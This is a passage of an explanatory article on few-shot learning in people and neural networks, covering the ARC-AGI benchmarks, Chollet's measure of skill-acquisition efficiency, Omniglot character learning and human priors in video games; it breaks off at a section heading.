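# Learning new skills from a few examples: people, neural networks and adaptation at test time

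## What does it mean to learn a new skill from a few examples?

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples, usually without being told the rule behind them. Someone who reads that "cat" becomes "tac" and "dog" becomes "god" will answer "drib" for "bird". Psychologists study this ability in people. AI researchers study it because neural networks, the software behind nearly all current AI systems, for a long time showed little of it. They learned skills from very large collections of examples and did badly on tasks unlike those in the collection. Researchers disagree about how true this still is. Much of the disagreement concerns a series of tests called ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

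### Training and test time

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that contains adjustable numbers, the weights. A large language model, the kind of network that writes text, can have billions of them. Training is the process that sets them. The weights start at random values. A training program then feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted answer (the loss), and shifts every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. It does this over and over, across a great many examples. The procedure is gradient descent, and for a single weight *w* one step is

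new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss at the old *w*)

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. Its only training example has input 2 and answer 6, so the right weight is 3. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope of that error is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. A second step on the same example brings the output to 4.56. Anyone who knows school algebra can find the weight in one step, but gradient descent approaches it gradually. The steps have to be small because a large network uses the same weights for many tasks, and a big correction for one example can damage what the network learned from earlier ones.

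Test time, also called inference time, is when someone gives the trained system a task to solve. By default, the weights stay fixed at test time, so a chatbot that answers a million questions in a day has the same weights in the evening as it had in the morning. Some newer systems, however, adjust their weights to the task they are given.

A trained network's high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence that it can learn a new skill. A chess program can beat every human player and still have no way of learning draughts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that, with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" levels of skill for a system, which hides how well it generalises. (ARC Prize is the nonprofit foundation, co-founded by Chollet and Mike Knoop in 2024, that now runs the tests.) Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a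 system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, interpret Chollet's idea to mean that on an ARC-AGI puzzle, the experience is the handful of examples and the skill is the rule behind them. The skill is tiny and need not last beyond the puzzle. Beger and colleagues distinguish this learning within a single task from continual learning, where a system keeps gathering knowledge over time.

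### An ARC-AGI-1 task

A task in the first version consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule makes from it. The solver then gets a new input, occasionally more than one, and has to produce the output. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper on the second version, gives the usual number of pairs as two to five. The average in Chollet's original set was 3.3. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use at most ten colours.

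The task file contains only lists of whole numbers, with each number standing for a colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a small task with two-by-two grids. Each input has one coloured cell and three blank ones, and each output has all four cells in that colour. The three examples use colours 1, 4 and 6. The test input has colour 8, in a corner that was blank in every example input. A solver that had only stored what happens to colours 1, 4 and 6 could not solve the test. The examples help only a solver that infers from them a rule for any colour in any position. Researchers in this field use "abstraction" to mean this kind of step, from particular cases to a rule that still holds when surface details change.

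The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and an answer with one wrong cell fails. Chollet originally allowed three attempts. The limit is now two, and ARC Prize (2025) applies it to both people and AI systems.

### A worked puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle in the ARC style. Dots are blank cells, G is grey and R is red.

```
Example 1    .........      .........
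             .GGG..G..  ->  .RRR..G..
             .GGG..G..      .RRR..G..
             ........G      ........G

Example 2    .G.......      .R.......
             GGG..GG..  ->  RRR..GG..
             .G....G..      .R....G..
             ...GG....      ...GG....

Example 3    ......G..      ......G..
             ......G..  ->  ......G..
             GG.......      RR.......
             GG..GG...      RR..GG...

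Test         G....GGG.
             G....GGG.  ->  ?
             .........
             ...GG....
```

One way to solve it is to group the grey cells into shapes first: every grid has three. Comparing each input with its output shows that nothing moves and nothing changes size, and that exactly one shape turns red. What remains is to find what singles out that shape. In the first example it has six cells against two and one for the others; in the second, five against three and two; in the third, four against two and two. So the rule could be "turn the largest shape red". But in all three examples the red shape is also the one furthest to the left, and "turn the leftmost shape red" reproduces every output just as well. On the test input the two rules part company:

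```
Largest          Leftmost
G....RRR.        R....GGG.
G....RRR.        R....GGG.
.........        .........
...GG....        ...GG....
```

The intended rule is "largest" because the puzzle's inventor meant it that way, but the three examples don't settle it. Another rule, "turn red every shape of four or more cells", also fits all three examples and gives the same test answer. It would go wrong only on a grid with two such shapes or none.

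In this puzzle, the "leftmost" answer gets 28 of the grid's 36 cells right, while a solver that returned the test input unchanged would get 30. Partial credit would therefore rank doing nothing above finding a sensible rule, a problem that exact matching avoids. Because two attempts are allowed, a solver that notices both rules can submit both grids and pass without deciding between them. If the test input had also put its largest shape on the left, both rules would have produced the same grid, and a correct answer would not have shown which rule the solver used.

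The examples in real tasks can also fit more than one rule. Beger and colleagues call ARC tasks "generally underspecified" and describe one from ARC-AGI-1 in which every grid is three cells by three, each row has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Two research groups had written programs to generate new examples of the task. One program makes only three-by-three grids. The other uses rows of varying width, divides them into three regions and colours each row by the region that holds the odd cell out. Both programs are consistent with the original examples, but Beger and colleagues think a solver would have little reason to arrive at the wider rule from those examples alone. That seems right, so fitting the examples is a weak requirement, and something the solver already has must make some rules more natural than others.

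### Core knowledge

The prior knowledge needed for ARC-AGI is meant to be a short list of basic notions, called the core knowledge priors. Chollet took the idea from developmental psychology, chiefly from Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that people are either born with these notions or gain them very early with hardly any teaching.

- Objects. Cells that touch or share a colour can form one thing, a thing persists when it moves or when something covers part of it, and things affect one another by contact.
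- Goals. People can read some pairs of grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line that finds its way round obstacles to a target.
- Number. This covers counting, sorting and comparing, and "which is the largest object?" is among Chollet's own examples.
- Basic geometry and topology: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, and being inside, outside or next to something.

Solving the invented puzzle requires most of these. A solver needs the idea of objects to identify the shapes being compared, number to find the largest one, and geometry to find the leftmost one.

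ARC-AGI tasks contain no words and no facts about the world. ARC Prize reasons that a task in written English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems that weren't trained on a great deal of text. It would also let developers supply the needed knowledge in advance, so the score would reflect their cleverness in encoding it. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, which rests on accumulated knowledge, and fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. ARC-AGI aims to test fluid intelligence.

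The comparison is still not perfectly even. A person sees a picture, whereas a language model often receives the rows of numbers as text, in which two cells that touch vertically are a whole row apart. The puzzles require only core knowledge, but nobody can check that a network trained on much of the internet brings nothing more to them.

### Three versions and their hidden tasks

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of grid puzzles like the ones above, most of which need only a step or two of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but combines several interacting rules in one puzzle, makes rules depend on context, and drops tasks that brute-force search had already solved. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the grid pairs with small video-game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. Its scoring compares the player's moves with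 a human baseline.

All the versions depend on keeping tasks secret. Once a task is public, its solution can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer correctly from memory. ARC Prize therefore divides the tasks into sets.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Shows the format and the core knowledge; anyone may train on it |
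| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Lets developers check their own systems |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Tests commercial models over the internet |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Final scoring of competition entries, which run offline |

ARC Prize added the semi-private set to the first version in mid-2024 because commercial models run on their owners' computers, so testing them means sending the tasks there. It requires the companies to agree to keep no data, but admits that some leakage over time is possible. To guard against this, it also releases a new version roughly every year. It watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks too, since a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private tasks are no longer fresh. In ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to ten percentage points when it verifies a result.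 It accepts up to three for ARC-AGI-2, whose evaluation sets it matched for difficulty by testing more than 400 members of the public.

ARC Prize builds the tests, publishes the verified scores and accepts donations, including from AI companies. It says that donors get no privileged access to hidden tasks, and an outside panel reviews its methods. One panel member, Melanie Mitchell, co-authored *PotARCin*, which presents evidence that high ARC scores can mislead.

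### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that neural networks cannot learn a new skill from a few examples at all. Chollet, quoted in ARC Prize's guide, said that language models fail on the ARC puzzles because "they're basically frozen at inference time". The evidence once seemed to support the claim. In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning technique that came close to solving the puzzles, and the guide reports scores below 5% from simply prompting a language model such as GPT-4 with them.

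That evidence is out of date. OpenAI's experimental o3-preview reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, according to the team's own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Anyone who still holds the strong form of the claim about grid puzzles has to narrow it. People usually do this by arguing that these systems succeed because they reason at length, search for programs or update their weights at test time, and that a network answering immediately from frozen weights still can't solve the puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* supports the first part of that argument, since it credits the breakthrough of late 2024 to methods of adapting at test time.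 But the narrower claim is mainly about one way of using networks, rather than about networks in general.

The weak form of the claim is that networks can do it but need far more data or effort than people. ARC Prize includes this comparison in its definition of artificial general intelligence, "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Keeping the test tasks secret does not prevent developers from training on similar tasks they make themselves. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) point out in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that competition, likewise ties the reasoning of current systems to the knowledge covered in their training.

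The weak form is hard to test because the result depends on what is counted. The person and the machine see the same three pairs in the puzzle, but they differ in the practice puzzles they saw beforehand, the text used in training, and the computation each answer takes. A fair count for the person would have to include a childhood spent looking at objects, and perhaps whatever evolution built in.

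## How few examples do people need, and what do they already know?

People can learn to recognise a new handwritten character from one example. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, showed forty online participants a single character and asked them to find it among twenty characters from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Each participant did this ten times, with a different alphabet each time, and was told after every trial whether the choice was right. Participants were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with the 95% expected from random guessing.

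The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The researchers built it by asking online workers to copy printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, and recorded both the path of the pen and the finished picture. They used 30 alphabets, including common ones such as Latin and Greek, as background training for computer models, and took the test characters from the other 20. They also retrained some of the models on only five alphabets, using two different sets of five, because most people know only one or a few.

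| Model | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, a neural network optimised for this task | 8.0% | |
| Ordinary convolutional network, a common design for images | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | |
| Direct comparison of the two images, with no learning | 38.8% | |

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the researchers' own model, is not a neural network. It treats a character as a short program for drawing it. The program fixes the number of strokes, builds each stroke from a library of small pen movements, and fixes where each stroke starts in relation to the earlier ones. Running the program produces one drawing, with some random wobble, and running it again produces a slightly different one. For a character *ψ*, a drawing *θ* and an image *I*, the model computes

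P(*ψ*, *θ*, *I*) = P(*ψ*) × P(*θ* | *ψ*) × P(*I* | *θ*)

where P(*ψ*) is how plausible the character is, P(*θ* | *ψ*) is how likely a writer is to draw it this way, and P(*I* | *θ*) is how likely those pen movements are to leave this picture. To classify a character, BPL works backwards. It finds a handful of programs that could have produced the single example, adjusts them to fit each of the twenty candidates, and picks the candidate they explain best.

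Lake and colleagues then disabled parts of the model. When they allowed only one stroke per character, so that BPL could no longer build characters from several parts, errors rose from 3.3% to 14.0%. When they removed what it had learned about how much a character varies from one drawing to the next, errors rose to 11.0%. So the model needed both the structure the researchers had built in and some of what it had learned from other alphabets.

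The comparison between the models isn't quite even, since BPL learned from pen movements and the networks learned only from pictures. The small gap between BPL and people probably isn't meaningful, because the participants answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy. Their 4.5% error rate is probably an upper limit.

Some participants also drew new versions of a character they had seen once, and BPL did the same. Judges who saw nine human drawings beside nine of BPL's identified the machine's drawings correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

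### Did neural networks catch up on Omniglot?

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of work by other groups, which had used much more background material. Several reported error rates between 2% and 5%, but most of those had made the test easier. They chose candidate characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and rotated the training characters by quarter turns to get four times as many.

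To find out how much this mattered, the reviewers retrained one of the leading systems, a prototypical network. It is an example of meta-learning, in which developers train a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Its error rate was 4.0% on the easier test and 13.7% on the original. The rate was 6.0% when rotated characters were added to its training, and about 30% when it trained on only five background alphabets.

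One network did get below the human error rate on candidates from a single alphabet, with 1.5%, after its developers trained it on rotated characters and randomly distorted images. So by 2019 a network could beat people at this task, though not with a person's experience of alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still treated the original version as open, citing the Omniglot team's view that deep networks had not reached the human level without heavy use of altered training images.

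### Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People do noticeably worse on ARC puzzles than at recognising a character.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Most workers got five random puzzles, with no time limit and three attempts at each. After each attempt, they learned only whether it was right. About ten people tried each puzzle. On the evaluation puzzles, the harder half, the average success rate was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. On the training puzzles, it was 76.2% after three.

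Individual scores varied widely around these averages. About a third of the people given evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter of the people given these puzzles dropped out early, and the 64.2% average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9% depending on how they would have done. Roughly one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, which looks more like giving up than applying a mistaken rule. LeGris and colleagues warn that higher pay or a different group of people might have produced a different average.

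They also report that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. This is a much easier standard to meet, because if only a third of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten will solve it is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%.

*ARC-AGI-2* reports tests of the second version on 407 members of the public. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150 plus $5 per solved task. Their results showed no clear relation to occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. People quote the paper's several success rates, and the figures for the first version, as if they all measured the same thing.

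| Figure | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97% and 98% | 1 | The scores of two individual testers on the private tasks |
| 98.8% | 1 | Public puzzles that at least one of about ten people solved in three attempts |
| 60.2% | 1 | The average success rate on public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts |
| 100% | 2 | Tasks in the evaluation sets that at least two people solved |
| 75% | 2 | The share of people's tries that succeeded, worked out for each task and then averaged |
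| 66% | 2 | The share of all tries that succeeded, pooled together |
| 62% | 2 | The same pooled share, including candidate tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |

The difference between 75% and 66% comes from how the scores are averaged. Suppose ten people try a hard task and five solve it, while two people try an easy task and both solve it. Averaging the two tasks gives 75%, but pooling the attempts gives seven out of twelve, or 58%. People also cite a figure of 60% for ARC-AGI-2, usually described as the average test-taker's score, which would make it closer to the pooled figures. It is unrelated to the 60.2% from the first version.

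The human panel scores 100% because ARC Prize kept only evaluation tasks that at least two people had solved. This sensibly rules out puzzles that only their inventor understands, but it doesn't mean that any one person scored 100%. A panel that gets credit whenever two of its members succeed will beat nearly all of them. Whether a machine outperforms people depends on which human figure is used, since the 2026 competition winner's 91.25% is well above the average person's result but below the panel's.

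Estimates of how long people take also vary. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, gives averages of about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. These figures are hard to reconcile with the studies. The online workers spent more than four minutes per attempt even on the easier half of ARC-AGI-1, though much of that time went on filling in the grid, and *ARC-AGI-2* itself gives an average of 2.7 minutes. Some people find some of these puzzles quick and easy, but this isn't true in general.

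### First-time players on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 games come without worked examples, so few-shot learning there means needing few moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) describes tests on 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game completed. The participants knew which actions were available, as AI systems do, but not that the games were connected to ARC Prize or AI.

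Each person could attempt a given game only once. ARC Prize had earlier collected data from visitors to its website, but some may have played anonymously before logging in, so their recorded first run might not have been their first. The controlled study replaced that data because a repeat player's move count partly measures memory.

ARC Prize's main result is again that people can solve all 135 games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. It had revised or excluded games that proved too difficult. In the published records, which cover 25 of the games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players of one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

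Finishing is a strict standard, though, and many of the people who didn't finish had clearly worked out most of the game. In the game that only two people finished, four others cleared eight of its nine levels.

ARC Prize scores AI systems by comparing their moves with a human baseline. It first used the second-best human player, but found that one lucky early choice could make a level's target very hard to match, so it now uses the median player on each level. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted when the test was released that the human 100% and the AI percentages are not on the same scale, and they still aren't. A typical person would probably not score 100% on the AI scale, because they don't finish most of the games.

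### What people bring to a new game

People rely on what they already know when they first play a video game, and *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much. The researchers built a small game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions about the goal. The researchers then made versions that kept the same underlying rules but hid some of the familiar cues. A different group of 120 online participants played each version, and each person played only once.

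| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so that platforms and ladders no longer stand out | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures replace the objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
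| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the cues about objects are hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the pictures. More basic expectations helped more, and players lost the most time when they could no longer see which things were separate objects or assume that things that look alike behave alike. With every cue about objects hidden, people wandered almost at random, and so many quit that the researchers raised the pay to keep them playing. If the people who quit were also the slowest, the estimate of 20 minutes to finish this version is too low.

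To test whether the changes had simply made the screen more confusing to look at, the researchers ran similar versions of a smaller game with a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards and had no earlier experience. Its performance hardly changed in most versions. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when things that looked alike no longer behaved alike, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in expectation that they will. So the slowdown in people came mostly from lost knowledge.

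Results from the same smaller game show a limit to this explanation. The agent needed about 4 million key presses to finish it, while people needed about 3,000. With the pictures disguised, people needed about 6,500, still some 600 times fewer than the agent. They could still use other knowledge, such as how gravity and arrow keys work, and the expectation that a game has a goal. There is no direct comparison for the version that gave people the fewest cues, because the full-sized game was too hard for the agents of 2018.

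Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, players assumed the goal was to reach a princess and went straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

ARC-AGI-3 stops people from using some of what they know but leaves them some of the most useful parts. Its designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They kept objects, simple physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people were a little over twice as slow without recognisable pictures and more than four times as slow when they could not make out the objects.

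### Is a lifetime a kind of pretraining?

Developers pretrain a large network on a huge, general collection of material before anyone gives it a particular task. People have arguably had similar preparation. Evolution shaped the human brain over a very long time, and someone awake for sixteen hours a day has had about 100,000 hours of seeing, hearing and handling things by the age of eighteen. If the two are comparable, a person who learns a written character from one example is doing much the same as a pretrained network that gets a few examples of a new task, and nearly all of the learning happened before those examples.

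The experiments above support much of this. The game players slowed down drastically without their earlier knowledge. In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues also accept that people never learn from scratch, as most of the networks they discuss do. But they reply that people have little *relevant* experience. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, and a network trained on five did far worse than people.

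That reply only partly answers the objection. The test matched people and networks on their experience of alphabets, but the networks had seen only characters, while the people had decades of general visual experience. A fairer test would give the network a large amount of general visual experience and very few alphabets. The reply does show that people's general experience carries over to a narrow task they have hardly practised. The same seems true of ARC puzzles. Few of the people tested can have practised them much, whereas the 2025 competition winners trained their system on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles.

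The part of the objection about evolution is weak for a different reason: evolution can pass on only genes, not examples. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each is some 750 megabytes for the whole body. A language model with a few hundred billion weights takes up hundreds of times more. Whatever people inherit must therefore be compact, perhaps a layout for the brain and some ways of learning. It can't be a store of past cases like the one that training can leave in a network's weights.

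If evolution supplied people with a few simple ideas, such as that the world contains separate objects, that would explain a large part of why they learn so quickly, even if it supplied no data. Nobody can remove parts of a person's starting knowledge, but researchers could do this with BPL. Without the idea that characters consist of several strokes, which takes one sentence to state, the model's errors rose to about the level of the ordinary neural network. Studies of infants fit this account reasonably well. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies have a basic notion of objects at two months, group similar things at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. A two-month-old has been awake for perhaps 500 hours, so the notion of objects is either partly inborn or learned very quickly, but the evidence doesn't show which.

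Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day will have encountered about 130 million by the age of eighteen, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. But people also have a great deal of experience of sight and touch that a model trained on text lacks, and this is relevant to ARC puzzles, which are about shapes and space. The objection that people have more experience from their own lifetimes to draw on is therefore strong for puzzles and games but much weaker for language.

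The narrower claim that people often need only one or a few examples, given everything they already have, still stands. If the same standard applies to machines, a pretrained network can also count as learning a task from a few examples. But a comparison of how efficiently people and networks learn has to account for what each already had, which Chollet's definition of intelligence tries to do.

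## Why were neural networks expected to fail at unfamiliar tasks?

By 2019 neural networks had beaten the best human Go players and come close to people at recognising objects in photographs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that results like these gave little reason to expect a network to cope with an unfamiliar task. He thought developers could get a high score on almost any fixed task without making the system better at learning new ones.

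### Buying a score

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, probably using abilities that also help with other tasks. We can't infer the same about a machine that plays well. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a program able to beat the world champion would need most of the abilities people use to think, including planning and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Researchers learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought.

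Deep Blue got its skill mainly from its programmers' knowledge. Programs can also get skill from data. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. If someone keeps generating data, the program will eventually play the game well. But its way of handling new situations never improves, however much data it stores, and it can't play a second game at all.

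Chollet thought the deep networks of his day worked in much the same way. In his view, they could reach any level of skill, but only if their training examples densely covered the situations they would face. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

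He did not rule out that some descendant of deep learning would generalise better. But he argued that a win at Dota 2 couldn't show this, because the developers knew the task in advance and had unlimited practice data.

### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Chollet sorted systems by how far from their past experience they can still work.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
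| None | Only cases that leave no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task, after many examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Situations its developers did not foresee, across a wide family of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

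François Chollet put deep learning at the local level of generalization and thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level, which ARC is meant to test.

Whether a task is new also depends on whose experience counts. A programmer could write rules for fifty kinds of puzzle, and the program would then solve puzzles that it had never processed but the programmer had foreseen. Chollet therefore asks for "developer-aware" generalisation, in which neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before. Hiding the ARC test tasks is one way to enforce this.

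### The formula

Chollet then turned his idea of intelligence, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency, into a formula:

*I* = average over the tasks in the scope of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems. For human-like intelligence, it is the tasks people can learn.
- *θ* is the skill threshold, the score at which a task counts as solved.
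- *ω* is the value placed on solving the task. It puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale.
- *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of practice, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only the courses that get the system to the threshold, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, *P* is prior knowledge and *E* is experience.

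The last three terms require a way to measure information, which Chollet takes from algorithmic information theory. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*. A million zeros have a small *H* because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses usually need a program that contains the whole list. *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given *t* as input.

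Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, *B* the system before it has practised, and *F* the shortest program that gets everything in the practice period right. Then

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *B*)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *F*, *B*) / *H*(*S*)

*E* = sum over practice steps of [*H*(*S* | system) − *H*(*S* | system, new data)] / *H*(*S*)

*P* is the share of the solution that the system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to *P*, so knowing French doesn't count against a system that is learning a card game. *GD* is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write, given the starting system and a program that only fits the practice examples. If that program also solves the real task, *GD* is zero.

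Chollet illustrates *GD* with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short program, "true if greater than zero", fits both points. The next point, −0.1, is "true", so that program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The simplest program that fits past examples can therefore fail on new ones. Similarly, in the invented grid puzzle, "leftmost" fits all three examples but fails on the test.

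*E* counts what a perfect learner could learn from new data that the system doesn't yet know. If the system fails to learn a fact, the fact counts again the next time it appears. In a lesson of a hundred practice steps, a fast learner that needs only ten adds to *E* during those ten, while a slow learner that needs all hundred adds to it throughout.

### Three systems with the same score

Suppose three systems learn a new card game to the same standard, and the shortest program that plays that well is 1,000 bits long. The first is a card-playing engine whose developers built in 900 of those bits. The other two are general learners that start with 300 relevant bits and get the remaining 700 from practice. One of them learns each fact the first time it sees it, while the other has to see each fact ten times. All three always reach the threshold, so *ω*, *θ* and the probabilities are the same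 for each and do not affect the comparison.

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-playing engine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slow general learner | 0.3 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Quick general learner | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The values of *GD* are invented, but they have to be lower for the engine because so little of the solution is left to write. All three players would tie in a league table. Under Chollet's formula, the quick learner rates about eight times as high as the others. The engine and the slow learner get equal ratings because the engine got its score from built-in knowledge and the slow learner from data.

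In this example, any system that ends up with the whole program must get all 1,000 bits from somewhere, so its *P* + *E* can't be much below 1. Oddly, this means that among systems that waste nothing, the formula ranks by *GD* alone.

### Two hours of Frostbite

The formula penalises slow learning but doesn't explain what makes a learner quick. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, had tried to identify what people have that the neural networks of the time lacked. Much of their argument concerns Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo piece by piece, avoids birds and bears, and has to reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

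In 2015 the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from the screen image and the score, matched or beat human play on 29 of 49 Atari games. It did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead. The human player was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The network trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 924 hours of play, and reused each frame about eight more times.

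| Player | Playing time | Score compared with the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 1.5% |
| Original network | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| Improved network | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| Improved network | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved network | 231 hours | 46% |
| Improved network | Full training | 83% |
| Two of the researchers | About 5 minutes | 81% and 94% |
| Two of the researchers | 15 to 20 minutes | 180% and 155% |

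The last two rows are weaker evidence than the rest. They come from an informal test in which two of the paper's co-authors played after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Each result is from a single session, while the professional's is an average over thirty. But the gap between minutes and hundreds of hours is too wide for these weaknesses to matter much.

Lake and colleagues also listed new goals that someone who knows Frostbite could take up at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every ice floe exactly once. The network had learned which moves raise the score, so each new goal would have required substantial retraining. They proposed three abilities to explain this difference between people and the network.

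Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can describe it as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, and can then recognise or sketch others like it. In the video game Frostbite, a person who sees several birds of the same kind expects them all to behave alike, including on a level with more of them.

People also use causal models, which are ideas about what produces the things they see. A player who thinks that touching the birds is fatal can work out what would happen on a route nobody has tried. People apply such models to each other too, so someone who watches an expert steer around the birds can infer that the birds are dangerous without losing a life.

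The third, learning to learn, means that what a person learned from earlier tasks helps them learn the next one faster. For example, people already know the wheels and handlebars from bicycles and scooters.

Networks could sometimes match people in one of these areas, but only after a lot of training. PhysNet, a network from Facebook's AI researchers, learned to predict whether a small tower of blocks would fall, and did as well as people on photographs of real towers. It needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement. People can also predict what would happen if some of the blocks were made of lead, or if somebody nudged the table.

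When a reviewer raised the objection about people's earlier experience, Lake and colleagues agreed and said their point was that machines should also bring reusable knowledge to new tasks. They took no position on whether that knowledge is inborn. They did not claim that networks could never acquire it, and they expected future networks to have some of these abilities.

The gap between people and neural networks on Atari games has since narrowed a great deal. In 2021 EfficientZero, a system that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan, beat the human benchmark on the median of 26 games after two hours of play on each, starting from scratch every time. This undercuts the idea that networks always need hundreds of hours of play, but it lends some support to Lake and colleagues' view that building a model is the way to learn faster.

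### Four years of flat scores

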